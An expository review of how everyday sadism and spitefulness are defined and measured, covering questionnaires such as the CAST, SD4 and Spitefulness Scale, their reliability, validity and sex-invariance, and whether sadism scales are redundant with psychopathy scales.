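# Measuring everyday sadism and spitefulness: questionnaires, behavioral tests and their limits

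## What everyday sadism and spite are, and how a personality test is judged

Everyday sadism is a tendency to enjoy causing or watching the suffering of others, in people who are neither psychiatric patients nor offenders. Spitefulness is a tendency to harm others even when doing so also harms oneself and brings no material gain. Psychologists treat both as personality traits that vary from person to person, as shyness does. They measure them mostly with questionnaires, and sometimes with laboratory tasks or games played for money. The field is young. Research on sadism long focused on sex offenders, and when Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues published *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* in 2014, they knew of no earlier measure of spite.

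### Enjoying harm

Paulhus, Buckels and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for Dark Personalities*, define sadism as "the tendency to enjoy causing, or simply observing, others' suffering". This covers both direct sadism, where the person inflicts the harm, and vicarious sadism, where the person only watches, and neither requires a crime. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, used the term everyday sadism for a milder appetite for cruelty among ordinary people, and cited the popularity of violent films, brutal sports and cruel video games as signs of it. The inference is weak, since people also watch boxing for the skill or the suspense.

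Some researchers want a wider definition of sadism. The handbook chapter *Sadism: the Dark Tetrad* (2025) includes cruelty meant to subjugate as well as cruelty for pleasure, and two existing questionnaires treat domination as central. Foulkes (2019), in the review *Sadism*, prefers the narrow definition. Every definition mentions pleasure but only some mention power, and a person may seek power over a victim because it feels good. Some evidence also supports the narrow definition. When Paulhus and colleagues measured dominance as a general trait, roughly the pursuit of status and respect, it was unrelated to sadism. This finding is not conclusive, because wanting respect at work is different from wanting to see someone grovel. Because definitions differ, two questionnaires with "sadism" in their titles may not measure the same thing.

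Sexual sadism is sexual arousal at another person's suffering. In one survey of 1,040 adults that Foulkes cites, 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behavior at least once, and outside prisons this usually happens between consenting partners. The current edition of the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, reserves its diagnosis of sexual sadism disorder for cases that cause distress, disrupt daily life or harm others. Early surveys found that people who practice consensual sadistic sex tend not to be cruel elsewhere. In one sample of offenders, however, 46.4% of those with sexual sadism also had a diagnosis of non-sexual sadistic personality disorder.

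*Cruelty in the Everyday* (2025), a review of more than 85 studies, treats everyday sadism as distinct from both criminal and consensual sexual sadism. *Psychopathy and Sadism* (2026), another systematic review, reports that researchers still actively dispute whether the sexual and everyday forms make up one continuum. The question remains open partly because Paulhus and colleagues found that, among 999 Canadian students, sadism predicted agreement with the statement "My sex drive is pretty high" better than narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy did. They say the link needs more focused research.

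In the late 1980s, an appendix to the DSM's revised third edition also listed a non-sexual disorder, sadistic personality disorder, as a category for further study. Forensic psychiatrists had seen patients in cases of domestic abuse, assault and murder who seemed to be cruel for pleasure. Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) explain in *Sadism and Personality Disorders* that later editions left the category out because it overlapped too much with antisocial and narcissistic personality disorders. Foulkes also reports worries that the label might expose prisoners to abuse by prison officers, or might let defendants claim reduced responsibility.

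Everyday sadism, unlike the abandoned diagnosis, doesn't imply illness, and anyone can have a little of it. Because non-sexual sadism is no longer an official diagnosis, researchers can't check a sadism questionnaire against clinicians' diagnoses, as they can with a depression questionnaire.

### Harm at a price, and harm in return

Marcus and colleagues count an act as spiteful only if it harms the person who does it as well as the victim. They took this rule from evolutionary biology, economics and game theory. Suppose a player can choose either $5 for each player, or $4 for herself and $1 for the other player. A spiteful player takes the second option, giving up $1 so that the other player gets $4 less. Spite differs from masochism because the spiteful person accepts the loss in order to hurt someone else.

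Literary Hub's *On Spite* mentions looser definitions, under which a spiteful person need only risk harm to themselves or gain nothing. The strict definition has a practical advantage, since little would separate spite from ordinary aggression or sadism if it didn't require people to harm themselves.

Vengefulness is a disposition to seek revenge for a real or imagined wrong. Neither sadism nor spite requires such a wrong.

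Sadism, spite and revenge are hard to tell apart from outside because they can lead to the same act. In an invented case, Mara and Tom share a bonus for a joint project. Mara emails their manager about a small mistake in their final report that is harmless to the client, and both lose $500. If she is sadistic, she did it to see Tom's face when he found out, and she would have preferred that it cost her nothing. If she is spiteful, she wanted Tom to end up with less and thought that was worth $500, whether or not she watched or enjoyed anything. If she is vengeful, she did it because Tom took credit for her work in the spring, and she would have left a blameless colleague alone.

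A person can also have more than one of these motives at once. Sadism involves enjoying the harm, spite involves accepting a loss to cause it, and vengefulness involves responding to a past injury, so Mara might give up $500 to repay an insult and enjoy doing it. To distinguish the motives, a researcher has to change the situation. The researcher can increase what a person must give up to do harm, remove the earlier wrong or hide the victim's reaction, and then see who still goes ahead.

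### The Dark Tetrad

Most researchers who study everyday sadism do so alongside three other socially aversive traits. In 2002 the psychologists Paulhus and Williams coined the name Dark Triad for narcissism (grandiosity and self-importance), Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation of other people) and psychopathy (callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behavior). Buckels and colleagues credit Chabrol and colleagues with suggesting in 2009 that sadism be added and the four traits be called the Dark Tetrad.

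The argument for adding sadism was that it shares the callousness of the other three traits but also involves being drawn to a victim's pain itself. A psychopathic person is indifferent to that pain, though they may find it useful. Spitefulness is one of several other traits proposed for the group. People high on one of these traits tend to be high on the others. This has led some psychologists to propose a single underlying disposition, the Dark Factor, and others to doubt that sadism and psychopathy are separate traits.

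All of these traits are mainly matters of degree. Tran, Bertl and colleagues (2018), in *I'll teach you differences*, gave questionnaires to 2,463 men and women and ran taxometric analyses, which test statistically whether a trait sorts people into separate kinds or spreads them along a scale. Sadism and the Dark Triad traits mostly spread people along a scale. In men but not women, though, the common core of the traits appeared to mark off a distinct group that was younger than the rest and scored high on every trait. This single result, found in only one sex, is weak evidence for a separate type of person.

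Any count of "sadists" therefore depends on the chosen cut-off. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a figure of around 7% for students who report subclinical sadism, and a stricter cut-off would give a smaller number. Paulhus and colleagues note that they use "sadists" as shorthand for people with high scores.

Some of the interest in measuring these traits comes from people concerned with artificial intelligence. A few individuals may come to direct very powerful AI systems, and David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, among others, have argued for screening such people for malevolent traits. The definitions suggest why sadism and spite would matter in that position. Someone who does harm only as a means has a reason to stop when it no longer benefits them. A sadistic person enjoys the harm itself, and a spiteful person will accept harm to themselves in order to hurt others, which makes the threat of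 punishment less effective. Screening also requires a more precise test than research does. Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out when a psychologist compares two groups of 500 students, but not when someone has to decide about one person.

### Judging a test

Almost every claim about these tests rests on correlations. A correlation, written *r*, states how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The formula is

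r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a sadism questionnaire and later give a stranger 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 blasts of loud noise. Both lists average 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the first average by the same person's distance from the second gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. The bottom of the fraction is √(10 × 10) = 10, so *r* is .80.

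Correlations between personality scores and behavior are usually much lower than that. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of .20 means that about 56% of the people in the top half on the questionnaire are also in the top half on the behavior. The share would be 50% with no correlation and 67% with a correlation of .50.

**Reliability** is how consistently a test gives the same score. Researchers most often report internal consistency, the extent to which a test's items agree with one another, and the usual index of it is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary about equally,

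α = k × r̄ / [1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

where k is the number of items and r̄ the average correlation between pairs of them. Seven items with an average correlation of .30 give 2.1 / 2.8, or .75. Fourteen items of the same quality give .86. Alpha goes up with length even when the questions get no better.

In one of their experiments, Buckels and colleagues used seven items on direct sadism and obtained an alpha of .61, which looks poor next to the .88 that Marcus and colleagues obtained among students with the 31-item draft of their spitefulness questionnaire. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of questions, since working backwards through the formula gives an average correlation between items of about .18 for the first and .19 for the second. A high alpha can also come from asking the same thing twice. "I enjoy hurting people" and "Hurting people is exciting" come from two different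 sadism scales, but people would be bound to answer them alike if both were in one test.

The shorter scale is still worse for measuring one person. On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 10, the conventional 95% margin around one person's score is 1.96 × 10 × √(1 − reliability). That is about 7 points either way with a reliability of .88, and about 12 with .61. Someone who scores 60 on the less reliable test could have a true score anywhere from slightly below average to far above it.

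Alpha comes from one sitting, so it cannot show whether a score lasts. A bad mood might push up every answer that day and leave alpha high. To measure test-retest reliability, researchers give the same people the same test twice and correlate the scores. The correlation shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. If four people score 10, 14, 18 and 22 in March and 12, 16, 20 and 24 in June, the retest correlation is a perfect 1, although everyone's score has gone up. If the sittings are only two days apart, people may remember what they answered.

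Low reliability also makes real relationships look weaker. If a trait and a behavior truly correlate at .60, and their measures have reliabilities of .61 and .80, a researcher can expect to observe a correlation of .60 × √(.61 × .80), or about .42.

**Validity** is how far a score reflects the trait it is named after and predicts the relevant behavior. A reliable test can have no validity. Shoe size, for example, gives the same result each time but would not measure cruelty. There are several kinds of evidence for validity.

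Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other measures of the same trait. The two sadism questionnaires that Buckels and colleagues used, the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale and the Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies, correlate above .60. That is a respectable correlation, but both questionnaires rely on self-report, and anyone who hides the truth on one will probably hide it on the other.

A test has discriminant validity if it does not correlate too strongly with measures of different traits. The dark traits are related, so their measures should still correlate somewhat. In the four-trait questionnaire by Paulhus and colleagues, the correlations between the subscales ran from .20 to .51 in a sample of 660 students, low enough to suggest four related traits rather than one. The evidence for the spitefulness questionnaire is more mixed. Its correlation with a measure of aggression was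 .52 among students and .58 among adults recruited online, a clear but incomplete overlap that Marcus and colleagues had expected. But its correlations with the components of psychopathy ranged from .22 to .71, and .71 is about what one would want from two tests of the same trait.

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict what people later do. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025) offers a partial check. People responded to short descriptions of someone suffering emotional harm, and their everyday sadism scores correlated .37 with willingness to inflict similar harm but only .13 with positive feelings about it. The second correlation is disappointing for a trait whose definition depends on enjoyment. For descriptions of more general harm, the correlations were higher, at .44 and .22 respectively.

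People who say they would hurt someone also may not do it. Buckels and colleagues came closer to testing real behavior by giving students a chance to kill pill bugs (a kind of woodlouse), or so the students believed, and to blast an unresisting opponent with noise. Students with higher sadism scores tended to do more of both. These small acts in a supervised room are weak evidence of what the same people would do if the stakes were higher and nobody was watching.

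## Questionnaires for sadism and spitefulness

Questionnaires are cheap and easy to send to hundreds of people at once. Test takers read short statements and mark how far they agree with each, usually from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the researcher adds or averages the numbers. A cruel person should disagree with some of the statements, so the researcher reverse-scores those first, turning a 1 into a 5 and a 2 into a 4.

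The table lists five widely used sadism scales and the main spitefulness scale. Multiple alphas for the same scale come from different samples or translations.

| Scale | Items | Answers | Sample item | Alpha | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Sadistic Impulse Scale (SSIS) | 10 | First "like me / unlike me", now usually 5 points | "Hurting people would be exciting" | .86; Spanish .78, Italian .80 | No separate scores for physical and emotional cruelty |
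| Varieties of Sadistic Tendencies (VAST) | 16 | 5 points | "I enjoy watching violent sports" | .61 for seven direct items | No separate scores for physical and verbal cruelty |
| Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP) | 9 | 5 points | "Being mean to others can be exciting" | .83; Spanish .75 | Little on watching harm |
| Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies (CAST) | 18 | 7 points | "I enjoy making jokes at the expense of others" | Subscales .81 to .83; Spanish .64 to .71 | Little on cruelty as a means of control |
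| Short Dark Tetrad (SD4), sadism items | 7 | 5 points | "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" | Within the recommended range | Physical cruelty |
| Spitefulness Scale | 17 | 5 points | Would take one punch so that a disliked person gets two | .94 (ordinal alpha) | Harm to people who have given no cause for it |

### Five sadism scales

O'Meara, Davies and Hammond (2011), in *The psychometric properties and utility of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale*, derived the SSIS from a longer questionnaire, the Sadistic Attitudes and Behaviors Scale. Its ten statements are blunt, and the original answer options, "like me" and "unlike me", could not record a slight attraction to cruelty. Later researchers have used five answer options instead. For example, Veggi, Benfante and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Tetrad personality traits and attitudes supportive of vindictive rape*, had 1,548 Italian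 adults answer from "not at all like me" to "very like me" and summed the answers into a total between 10 and 50. The scale has no separate scores for different kinds of sadism. Foulkes points out in *Sadism* that an item such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment" covers both physical and psychological harm, so two people with the same total may have different habits.

The VAST measures direct and vicarious sadism separately. The version on PsyToolkit, a website for running psychological studies online, has nine direct and seven vicarious items, and researchers average each set. Because the scored items are all negative, this version also includes friendly ones, such as "I am considered to be a kind person", that don't count toward the score. The alpha of .61 that Buckels and colleagues reported was for a set of seven direct items.

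Buckels and Paulhus then expanded the VAST into the CAST, first presented on a conference poster in 2013. They divided direct sadism into verbal (six items) and physical (five items) subscales and kept a vicarious subscale (seven items). In *The psychology of everyday sadism*, Buckels gave the CAST to 5,553 university students and other adults. Factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike, supported the three subscales. High scorers reported less empathy, and scores were unrelated to emotional stability, which the scale is not meant to measure. In further samples totaling 2,779 people, CAST scores strongly predicted online trolling, the deliberate provocation of strangers. In *A psychometric investigation of the Comprehensive Assessment of Sadistic Tendencies*, Amrhein (2018) called the CAST the field's most popular sadism measure and found the same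 three groups of items among 432 undergraduates.

In *The Assessment of Sadistic Personality*, Plouffe, Saklofske and Smith gave 20 items to 199 students, then cut the list to nine and tested those on another 202. They think sadism involves power as well as pleasure, so the items cover subjugation ("I never get tired of pushing people around"), pleasure in cruelty and lack of empathy. Foulkes objects that lack of empathy is more typical of psychopathy than of sadism. The nine items produce a single score, so a user can't tell which of the three raised it.

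The SD4 has the shortest of these sadism scales. *Screening for Dark Personalities* describes how Paulhus and colleagues developed it with samples of 868 online workers, 999 students and 660 students. Their initial pool included physical items such as "I like to hurt people", but answers to these correlated with answers to the psychopathy items. So they removed most of the physical content and relied largely on enjoyment of violent sports, violent media and live fist-fights. This made the sadism and psychopathy subscales more distinct, but it left out much of what people ordinarily mean by sadism. Someone who enjoys hurting a partner but finds boxing dull could get a low score. Researchers may print the sadism items under the softer heading "mean", a change that made little difference to the average score.

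Pineda, Piqueras and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday sadism*, gave the SSIS, the ASP and the CAST to the same 2,160 Spanish speakers. SSIS and ASP scores correlated at .72. Dividing by √(.78 × .75) to correct for the unreliability of both scales gives .94, which means the two would rank people almost identically if neither had random error. The same correction gives .78 for the SSIS and the whole CAST, but only .54 for the SSIS and the CAST's vicarious subscale, so enjoyment of watching violence is evidently related to a wish to hurt people but far from identical to it.

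On all three scales, most people score close to the minimum. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Spanish speakers averaged .48 on the CAST, .42 on the ASP, .36 on the SSIS and only .16 on the CAST's physical subscale. Adolescents score low too. *Dark tetrad personality traits also play a role in bullying victimization* (Pineda, Rico-Bordera and colleagues, 2022) reports an average ASP score of 5.7 out of a possible 36 among 393 pupils in Spain. Because so many people score near zero, these scales barely distinguish between ordinary, mostly harmless respondents. They may work better among high scorers. Amrhein found that the CAST is most informative at the high end, where it separates moderately sadistic people from very sadistic ones. Screening would require precision in that range, but too few respondents score high enough for researchers to study it well.

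### Pleasure, past conduct and taste

Pleasure in another's suffering is central to every definition of sadism, yet many questionnaire items don't mention it. Lasko (2021), in *Articulating the Heart of Darkness*, considers this perhaps the most glaring problem with current sadism measures. Of the ten SSIS items, four concern the respondent's own enjoyment of hurting people or seeing them hurt. A fifth, "People would enjoy hurting others if they gave it a go", expresses a view of human nature that a gentle but pessimistic person might share. The other five concern violent fantasies, hurting people "because I could", humiliating others "to keep them in line", a denial that one would hurt anyone, and anger. Foulkes singles out the anger item, "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", as reflecting poor emotional control or provocation.

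Items about past conduct don't identify the motive. "I was purposely mean to some people in high school", from the CAST, applies both to someone who enjoyed tormenting classmates and to someone who joined in for fear of becoming the next target. A 50-year-old who was cruel at 16 and has been kind ever since would also have to agree with it. People could disagree with the VAST's "I never said mean things to my parents" for many reasons besides sadism. The SD4 item "I know how to hurt someone with words alone" describes an ability that, as Foulkes notes, everyone has.

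The vicarious items mostly measure taste in entertainment. Three of the seven on the CAST concern fiction: blood in video games, gory films, and playing a villain who tortures other characters. The other four involve real people, as in "In professional car-racing, it's the accidents that I enjoy most". Enjoying a real driver's crash seems closer to sadism than enjoying a special effect, but both count equally toward the score.

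The total CAST score can mislead because it combines enjoyment of watching violence with enjoyment of hurting people. Suppose Dan and Eve answer the questionnaire on its seven-point scale. Dan loves violent entertainment but would never hurt anyone. He scores 7 on all seven vicarious items and 1 on the other eleven, so his average is (49 + 11) / 18, or 3.3. Eve scores 7 on all five physical items, including "I enjoy tormenting people", and 1 on the other thirteen, so her average is (35 + 13) / 18, or 2.7. Dan therefore appears more sadistic than Eve. The example is extreme, since people like Eve would probably agree with some verbal items too, but it is a good reason to report the subscales separately.

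Studies of behavior provide some support for measuring physical and vicarious sadism separately. Wehner, Ziegler and colleagues (2022), in *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, gave a German version of the CAST to 222 psychology and medical students and asked about their interest in fire and whether they had ever deliberately set one. Physical sadism was associated with both interest in fire and fire setting, while vicarious sadism was associated only with interest. Only 16 of the students had set a fire, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

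Some items concern control. The longer, 20-item version of the ASP includes "I would hurt someone if it meant I would be in control", and the CAST's physical subscale includes "I have dominated others using fear". Agreeing with these items counts as sadism under the wide definition, which includes power, but under the narrow one it could just as well reflect ambition. The physical subscale also includes "I enjoy hurting my partner during sex (or pretending to)", so someone interested only in consensual sexual play will score higher for physical cruelty.

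To find out what the scales have in common, Lasko gave 504 students the items of the SSIS, the CAST and the 20-item ASP together, all with the same five answer options. Lasko expected the items to form three groups, for direct physical, sexual and indirect sadism, but the analysis produced four groups that largely followed the original questionnaires. One consisted of eleven ASP items, another of five verbal CAST items and a third of five vicarious CAST items. The fourth combined six SSIS items with two from the CAST's physical subscale and one from the ASP. ASP items about subjugation, pleasure and lack of empathy fell into the same group, although the ASP treats these as distinct. One explanation for the four groups is that each questionnaire measures a different part of sadism. Another is that people respond to a questionnaire's style of wording, or settle into a pattern when they answer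 similar items in a row. The result doesn't show which is right, but it suggests caution about treating every statistical factor as a separate kind of cruelty.

One remedy would be to make every item about pleasure. The Negative Social Potency subscale of the Social Reward Questionnaire, which Foulkes helped develop, does this by starting each item with "I enjoy". But Foulkes concedes that one item, about being nice to people only for gain, sounds more Machiavellian than sadistic, and that the subscale is too short to distinguish types of sadism.

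Reverse-scored items have also caused problems. Researchers include them so that people who agree with everything don't get high scores. In the Spanish data of Pineda and colleagues, all four reversed items on the three scales had loadings below .30. (A loading is the strength of the link between an item and the factor it should reflect.) One was the CAST's "There's way too much violence in sports", which people who simply enjoy rugby would also disagree with. Pineda and colleagues kept these items so that other researchers could compare results across countries. The SD4's developers removed all of theirs. When they corrected for a general habit of agreeing, which could have inflated the correlations among the four subscales, the correlations fell only slightly.

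### The Spitefulness Scale

Marcus and colleagues began with 31 one-sentence situations, which two of them wrote with some help from colleagues and graduate students. Each situation involved harm to someone else and at least minor harm to the respondent, such as a fine, a punch or lost time. They gave the items to 946 students at two American universities and to 297 American adults recruited online, who received a dollar each. In the students' answers, one factor accounted for much more of the variation than any other. Its eigenvalue, which measures this, was 9.70, against 2.47 for the next factor. The ratio of 3.9 exceeds the 3 to 1 that researchers commonly require before treating a set of items as measuring one trait.

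They chose the final items with item response theory, which models how the chance of a given answer rises with the underlying trait. In the version they used,

P(answer k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is a person's spitefulness in standard deviations from the student average and b is the level at which half of people would give answer k or higher. The slope a states how sharply the item separates people just below that level from people just above it.

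The best item by this standard is about paying more for goods and services if people one dislikes have to pay even more. Its slope is 2.84, and its b for agreeing or strongly agreeing is 1.79. According to the formula, about 0.6% of people with average spitefulness would agree, compared with 64% of people two standard deviations above average. Marcus and colleagues kept the 17 items with slopes of 1.06 or more; the next best had a slope of .87. The weakest item they kept, a reversed one about hoping that officials one opposed will succeed, has a slope of 1.06 and a b of 3.18. Over the same range of spitefulness, the chance of a spiteful answer to it rises only from 3% to 22%.

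The shorter scale had an alpha of .94, compared with .88 for the 31-item draft. Dropping weak items should help, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the .94 is an ordinal alpha. Ordinal alpha treats each answer from 1 to 5 as a rough record of a more finely graded opinion, and it is usually higher than standard alpha. By the formula for alpha given earlier, a value of .94 would require an average correlation between items of about .48, far above the draft's .19. A simple sum of the answers is likely to have a reliability somewhat below .94.

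Choosing items by slope also changed what the scale measures. One rejected item read, in part, "I have intentionally done something to hurt someone else", and specified that the respondent knew the act would hurt them both. That is close to the definition of spite, but the item's slope was only .81. Another rejected item, about preferring no raises at all to seeing co-workers get larger ones, had a slope of .84. Six of the original 31 items described the victim as someone the respondent does not like, and all six were kept, including the three with the steepest slopes.

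Six of the final 17 items involve someone the respondent dislikes. Two concern punishment that someone deserves, and two concern the success of elected officials whom the respondent opposed. In four more, the other person has complained, looked impatient or seemed to be rushing the respondent. Only the remaining three involve people who have given no such cause. One is about a driver waiting for a parking space, and two are about classmates who stand to receive more extra credit than the respondent. The extra-credit items may capture rivalry. A strict definition of spite requires neither a wrong nor a rival, yet a vengeful or competitive person could score high on this scale without wishing harm on a blameless stranger. So could a moralist who would accept some inconvenience to see a cheat punished. Researchers could test this by rewriting the items with neutral victims and seeing how many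 high scorers still agree.

The losses people are asked to accept are also mostly small. Being slow to leave a parking space takes a few seconds, and "a small sum of money" could mean a dollar. Because nearly all the items describe hypothetical choices, agreement shows at most that someone can imagine accepting the loss. Games with real money are a better test of whether they would. A few items also mention enjoyment, for example "Part of me enjoys seeing the people I do not like fail", so some overlap with sadism is inevitable.

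Besides being more aggressive and callous, high scorers tended to be less agreeable, less conscientious and less prone to guilt. Guilt-proneness had one of the larger correlations with spitefulness, at −.51 among students and −.48 among the other adults. High scorers also had somewhat lower self-esteem. Fragile, easily wounded narcissism correlated .27 with spitefulness among students and .44 among the other adults, while a liking for leadership and authority hardly correlated with it (.11 and .06).

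Psychoanalysts had long described their spiteful patients as full of shame, but shame-proneness at first seemed unrelated to the scores (−.05 among students). The trouble is that people prone to shame are usually prone to guilt as well, and guilt goes with less spite. A partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third variable explains. With a correlation of .49 between shame and guilt, it is

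[−.05 − (−.51 × .49)] / √[(1 − .51²)(1 − .49²)] = .27

The correlation was .38 among the other adults. People who feel bad about themselves but not about what they have done therefore tend to be more spiteful. All of these correlations are between self-reports, and Marcus and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single method may have distorted them.

Two of the scale's makers have since studied spite and envy. In *Spitefulness and envy*, Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025) distinguished benign envy, roughly the wish to rise to another person's level, from malicious envy, the wish to see that person brought down. Among 901 students, spitefulness was associated with malicious envy, even after the researchers took basic personality traits into account, but not with benign envy. In two further samples, of 356 students and 748 other adults, they also measured justice sensitivity, or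 how strongly people react to unfairness. Spiteful people tended to see themselves as victims of injustice and to care little about whether they treated others fairly. These tendencies statistically accounted for at least part of the link between spite and malicious envy. Unexpectedly, seeing oneself as a victim also linked spite indirectly to benign envy.

These results suggest that spiteful people often have a grievance. But part of the link may come from the questionnaires, because people with grievances will tend to score high on items about disliked people and deserved punishment, whether or not grievance is part of spite. The link also does not show that a sense of injustice makes people spiteful, since spiteful people may look for injustices to justify themselves.

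### Men, women and translations

Men score higher than women on most of these scales, but the gap depends heavily on the items. Pineda and colleagues found gaps of .34 standard deviations on the CAST's physical subscale, .41 on the SSIS, .51 on the ASP, .60 on the CAST's verbal subscale, 1.01 on its vicarious subscale and 1.07 on the SD4, which has many items on violent entertainment. If scores followed a bell curve, the average man would outscore about 63% of women on physical sadism and 84% on vicarious sadism.

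The gap between men's and women's scores may be real, or the items may work differently for the two sexes. Suppose a man and a woman are equally fond of cruelty, but he grew up playing violent games and she did not. He will agree more strongly with an item about blood in video games and score higher because of his hobby. Psychologists check for this by testing measurement invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items group together in both sexes. Metric invariance means that each item is as closely related to the trait in men as in women. Scalar invariance means that men and women with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average. Researchers need scalar invariance to safely compare the average scores of men and women.

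Few of the sadism scales clearly show scalar invariance. *The Dark Side of Humanity Scale* (Katz, Harvey and colleagues, 2021) reports that Min and colleagues compared three of them in 2019 and found that every SSIS item worked alike in men and women, while one ASP item and three CAST items did not. The CAST also lacked scalar invariance in that study. *A psychometric investigation of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality* (Plouffe, Smith and Saklofske) found metric but not scalar invariance for the ASP among 638 Canadian students, although a later study from the same group judged the scale comparable across the sexes. The SD4 has shown scalar invariance, but the best-fitting version used only 12 of its 28 items.

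Amrhein, by contrast, concluded that the sex difference on the CAST was a true difference in sadism. Both explanations are probably partly right. Spanish men scored higher than women even on the SSIS, whose items seem to be unbiased, so part of the gap is probably real. However, O'Meara and colleagues found no sex difference when they introduced that scale. The much larger gap on items about violent entertainment is probably due in part to differences in taste. Applying a single cut-off to CAST or SD4 scores would therefore select more men than women, without showing how many of those selected merely like violent films.

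Katz and colleagues responded with a new 42-item questionnaire for dark traits, designed to work the same way in both sexes. They began with 192 candidate items, including some on online trolling, which earlier scales largely omit. They tested the scale on 2,409 people across four samples. Respondents answer on a six-point scale from "not at all like me" to "very much like me", and one of the four subscales, sadistic cruelty, has an alpha of .88. The new scale does not reproduce the Dark Tetrad, because Machiavellianism and the callous, manipulative side of psychopathy merged into a single factor. This may make its results harder to compare with those of older studies.

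The Spitefulness Scale appears to do better. Marcus and colleagues tested whether each of the 17 items worked the same way for men and women, for students and other adults, and for white and minority respondents, and found no biased items. But their criterion was lenient. To avoid false alarms from running many tests on an imperfect model, they flagged an item only if its test statistic exceeded about 77 to 83, whereas the usual threshold for a single test would be 9.5. A few items exceeded 9.5 in each comparison, and the largest value was 21.3. Large biases are therefore unlikely, but small ones could remain. Men scored .30 standard deviations higher than women, and younger adults scored higher than older ones (r = −.27 with age). The students also scored higher than the online adults, but that difference disappeared once Marcus and colleagues controlled for age.

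Translated sadism scales have worked fairly well, with some loss of internal consistency. The German CAST subscales had alphas of .80 to .83, about the same as in English, while the Spanish subscales had lower alphas and the Italian SSIS had an alpha of .80. Pineda and colleagues found that Spanish answers fitted the intended structure of all three scales. They regard sadism as stable across societies because the same items group together and the same patterns recur, such as higher scores for men. This isn't enough to conclude that a score of 2 reflects as much sadism in Madrid as in Toronto, which would require a direct test of scalar invariance between languages.

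In some other countries, the questionnaires' factor structure has differed. In Brazil, answers to the CAST formed one factor instead of three. *The Shorter Dark Tetrad for Muslim Societies* describes a study of 370 young adults in the Punjab, in which the SD4's four traits emerged clearly only after the researchers dropped an item from each subscale. Psychologists in Pakistan set out to develop a local measure, arguing that existing scales concentrate on overt cruelty and may miss forms that depend on close relationships in more collectivist societies.

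## Whether sadism scales measure anything that psychopathy scales do not

In theory, psychopathy involves indifference to other people's pain and sadism involves enjoying it, but some psychologists think the questionnaires for the two traits measure the same thing.

### One trait under two names

A jangle fallacy is the mistake of treating one trait as two because it has two names. *Bridging the gap between clinical and subclinical aversive personality research* (Scholz, 2024) gives the example of grit, which matches the older trait of conscientiousness so closely in pooled studies that the two are equivalent. According to *Manoeuvering through the jangle jungle* (Horsten, 2023), a new trait is probably distinct if researchers can separate it from existing traits both in theory and in data. Sadism meets the theoretical condition, so the dispute is about whether the data separate it from psychopathy.

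Researchers usually run two tests. One estimates how strongly the traits would correlate if the questionnaires had no measurement error. With several scales for each trait, researchers can treat the trait as a factor, meaning whatever its scales have in common, and estimate the correlation between the two factors. If all the scales are about equally good,

latent correlation = C / √(A × B)

where A is the average correlation between two psychopathy scales, B the average between two sadism scales, and C the average between a psychopathy scale and a sadism scale. The result comes close to 1 when a psychopathy scale agrees with a sadism scale almost as well as it agrees with another psychopathy scale.

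The other test compares how the two traits correlate with other variables, such as empathy and aggression. Psychologists call this pattern of correlations a nomological network. If sadism and psychopathy are the same trait, their patterns should match, apart from chance. But if psychopathy involves impulsiveness and sadism doesn't, psychopathy scores should predict impulsive behavior better than sadism scores do.

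In *The next distinction without a difference* (2023), Blötner and Mokros found that the sadism and psychopathy factors from short scales correlated almost perfectly and had nearly identical correlations with other variables. Some core features of psychopathy correlated more strongly with sadism scores than with psychopathy scores, and vice versa.

Short scales were a weak point, since a few items may miss what makes a trait distinctive. Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant*, therefore used long scales, in samples of 1,076 and 507 people, and chose comparison variables that were more likely to separate the traits. They again found the measures redundant. The systematic review *Psychopathy and Sadism* gives their latent correlations as .94 to .98. FORRT, an open-science organization that keeps a public record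 of replications, lists the study as a successful replication, but it was not independent, because Blötner and Mokros worked on both papers.

A correlation of .95 between psychopathy and sadism would mean that the two traits are barely distinct, and that a sadism scale adds almost nothing to a psychopathy scale. If scores follow a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy would almost certainly be between 1.3 and 2.5 standard deviations above average in sadism. Callous people who take no pleasure in cruelty would be rare.

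The raw correlations in the replication were much lower. The table shows how three sadism scales correlated with three psychopathy questionnaires: the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP-4), the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) and the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM). The TriPM has separate scores for meanness, disinhibition and boldness, and the table includes two of them.

| Psychopathy measure | ASP | CAST | VAST |
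|---|---|---|---|
| SRP-4 | .70 | .68 | .56 |
| LSRP | .66 | .59 | .47 |
| TriPM, total | .65 | .64 | .55 |
| TriPM, meanness | .74 | .62 | .61 |
| TriPM, disinhibition | .55 | .61 | .37 |

Random error accounts for only part of the gap between these figures and .94. To raise the LSRP's correlation with the VAST from .47 to .94, both scales would need reliabilities of about .50, well below the usual values. The rest of the gap arises because a factor keeps only what several scales share. It discards anything that just one of them covers, such as the VAST's items on violent sports, along with the random error.

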